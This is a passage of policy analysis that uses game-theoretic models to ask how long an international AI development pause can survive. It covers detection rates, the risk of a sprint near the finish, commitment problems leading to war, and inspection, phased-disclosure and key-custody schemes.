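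2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw)

This requires mw to be at least 0.383, which corresponds to a 32% chance of catching the cheat. But monitoring at a rate of m per month lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and restraint is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 0.056 a month.

| Months since the pause began | Months needed to catch up | Detection rate needed, per month | Will both countries pay? |
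|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, but if the cost doubles, the agreement never starts. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, the limit falls to 10.9 months. Rivals that are closer in strength have less time. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

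These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so they are not forecasts. The model also leaves out false alarms, and its monitoring cost covers the resources used but not the secrets revealed. With Gan's numbers, the agreement would not start if including the loss of secrets raised that cost by 75%.

A 32% chance of detection may also be too low for a rival that fears superintelligence. That chance makes cheating unattractive to a country with exactly these payoffs, but if the country cheats anyway, it succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would require a detection rate of 0.19 a month. Each country would then lose about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from restraint.

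In Gan's model, a rival can respond to cheating only by restarting its own programme. A rival that can also sabotage the cheater may have more time to respond, since it could still attack after falling behind. But it could not rely on sabotage if the cheater had used its lead to improve its defences.

More frequent proofs would leave more time to respond. Suppose a project reports every three months and the rival takes a month to check each report. A forbidden run that starts just after a reporting period begins could go unnoticed for four months. After two years of Gan's pause, that would leave less than two months to respond. Limiting new chips would also help, because growing compute shortens the time to catch up.

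### A sprint near the finish

More transparency can make matters worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can. The state that deploys first pays I. With probability π, the system is safe and that state wins a prize V. Otherwise, there is a catastrophe and each state loses D.

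D falls on both states whichever one deploys, so it does not affect the choice between going first and letting the other go first. If the winner takes everything, a state deploys once V exceeds I/π, but it expects to gain from deploying only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 200, these thresholds are 12.5 and 62.5. If the prize V is worth 40, a state deploys even though it expects to lose 18, because it expects to lose 40 if it lets the other go first.

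Monitoring reduces the pressure to rush in this race while both states are far from the finish, because each can see that it has time to work on safety. Near the finish, Tan argues, monitoring could show the slower state that it is about to lose, which might lead it to rush out an unsafe system. Tan argues this informally and does not derive it from the equations. The model also assumes that the other state will go ahead if the first one waits, which is what an agreement would try to prevent. Neither state can use sabotage in the model, but under MAIM the slower state might attack its rival instead of rushing.

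The risk of sabotage depends on what the monitoring reveals. A monthly capability score would show a rival how close the project was to finishing. A proof that every run stayed below a fixed limit would not reveal this, as long as the limit was well below the danger point.

Tan proposes that the winner share the prize. In the example above, guaranteeing the loser about 44% of it would stop both states from deploying at an expected loss. But the winner would have to keep that promise after becoming far more powerful than the loser, the same power-shift problem that weakens pledges of restraint.

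### A rival that believes the proof and still attacks

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that a large, rapid shift in power can lead two states to war even if neither is mistaken about the other. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its new power, but the other state knows that the promise will not bind the rising state later.

The numbers in this example are invented. The project's state and its rival divide something worth 100 this year and 100 next year. The rival would win a war today with probability 0.7, and the winner would take everything in both years. Each side would lose 20 by fighting, so war now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to the rival. By next year its chance of winning will have fallen to 0.2, and a war over the remaining 100 would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0. The project's state will then have no reason to give it anything. That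 state can credibly offer at most this year's 100, which is less than 120, so the rival attacks.

Both states would prefer a peaceful split of 140 for the rival and 60 for the project's state to a war, from which the project's state expects only 40. But 40 of the rival's share would have to come next year, when the project's state could refuse to hand it over. If the rival's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, it could still expect 30 next year. The rival could then get up to 130 from peace, and the two states could reach a deal.

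A proof of compliance shows the rival where the project stands today, which neither side disputed in this example. It prevents war only if it also makes the rival confident that the shift will be slow. Gan adds that the shift may be invisible. A project can prove every month that it has trained nothing forbidden while its growing stock of chips makes a later breakout faster. A rival that believes every proof may still prefer to attack this year, especially if the project is moving its chips underground.

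The project has just as much reason to doubt the rival. Suppose a proof lowers the rival's belief in a violation to 0.05, and the rival promises not to attack. At the earlier cutoff of 0.2, it has no reason to attack. But if it later decides that losing the race would be five times as bad as it first thought, the cutoff falls to 0.04 and it would gain by breaking its promise, even though the project had done nothing wrong. It would also still have everything it learned from the inspections.

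The rival may also lower the limit, possibly in good faith. If training methods improve sixfold a year, a limit that tracks capability falls by about half during a 145-day run, so a project that started within the limit could exceed it before finishing. The project should insist that the limit in force on the first day applies to the whole run, and that any later reductions follow a published schedule. These rules would not stop a rival that had decided to attack, but they would make it harder to present the attack as enforcement.

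### Giving the rival a reason to keep its word

*Reciprocal inspection* gives each side something to lose. A rival that attacks can no longer inspect the project, and it risks retaliation against its own data centres by a state whose inspectors have been inside them. A company cannot arrange this alone, because only its government can offer the rival access to other sites or demand access in return.

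Equal access may not affect both sides equally, because the side with better methods has more to lose from leaks. The side that expects to do worse in an open race may also have more reason to cheat. In Gan's example, the agreement lasts 18.9 months if each country would end up with half the control after a race, but only 2.9 months if the leader would end up with 60%, because the follower then gains less from restraint and is more tempted to advance in secret.

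In *phased disclosure*, the project reveals a little at a time and stops if the rival breaks the agreement. Suppose the agreement is worth 20 to the rival, and exploiting everything the project might disclose is worth 40. The rival gains more by breaking the agreement if the project discloses everything at once. With five stages worth 8 each, the rival at first gains more by continuing.

This works best for information that goes out of date. If each stage loses its value before the next one arrives, the rival never holds information worth more than 8. But a site plan stays useful for years. If the information from all five stages keeps its value, the rival holds 24 after the third and can profitably break the agreement. The project should start with evidence such as monthly compute totals, and put off anything that would help an attacker find its transformers or cooling pumps. It can commit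 to its training records now and reveal them a year or two later, when its methods are less valuable. The delay makes those records much less useful for stopping a run in progress, though the prospect of later exposure may still deter cheating.

With *third-party custody*, a neutral body holds the evidence and opens it only under agreed conditions, such as an unresolved alarm. The project could encrypt its records and divide the key among five custodians in different countries, so that any three could open the records but any two could learn nothing. If each custodian has an independent 10% chance of leaking its part, the chance that three or more leak is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single custodian with the whole key. If each also has an independent 10% chance of refusing a legitimate request from the rival, the chance that enough refuse to block it is about 0.9% too. Neither figure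 holds if one powerful state can pressure several custodians at once.

Baker expects projects to trust a third party more readily than a rival, but says that such a body may take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. One compromise is for a national verification office to hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Custodians can also hold copies of the evidence, so that a project could still show it had complied if an attack destroyed its own copies. A rival that expects the world to see that evidence has one more reason not to strike.
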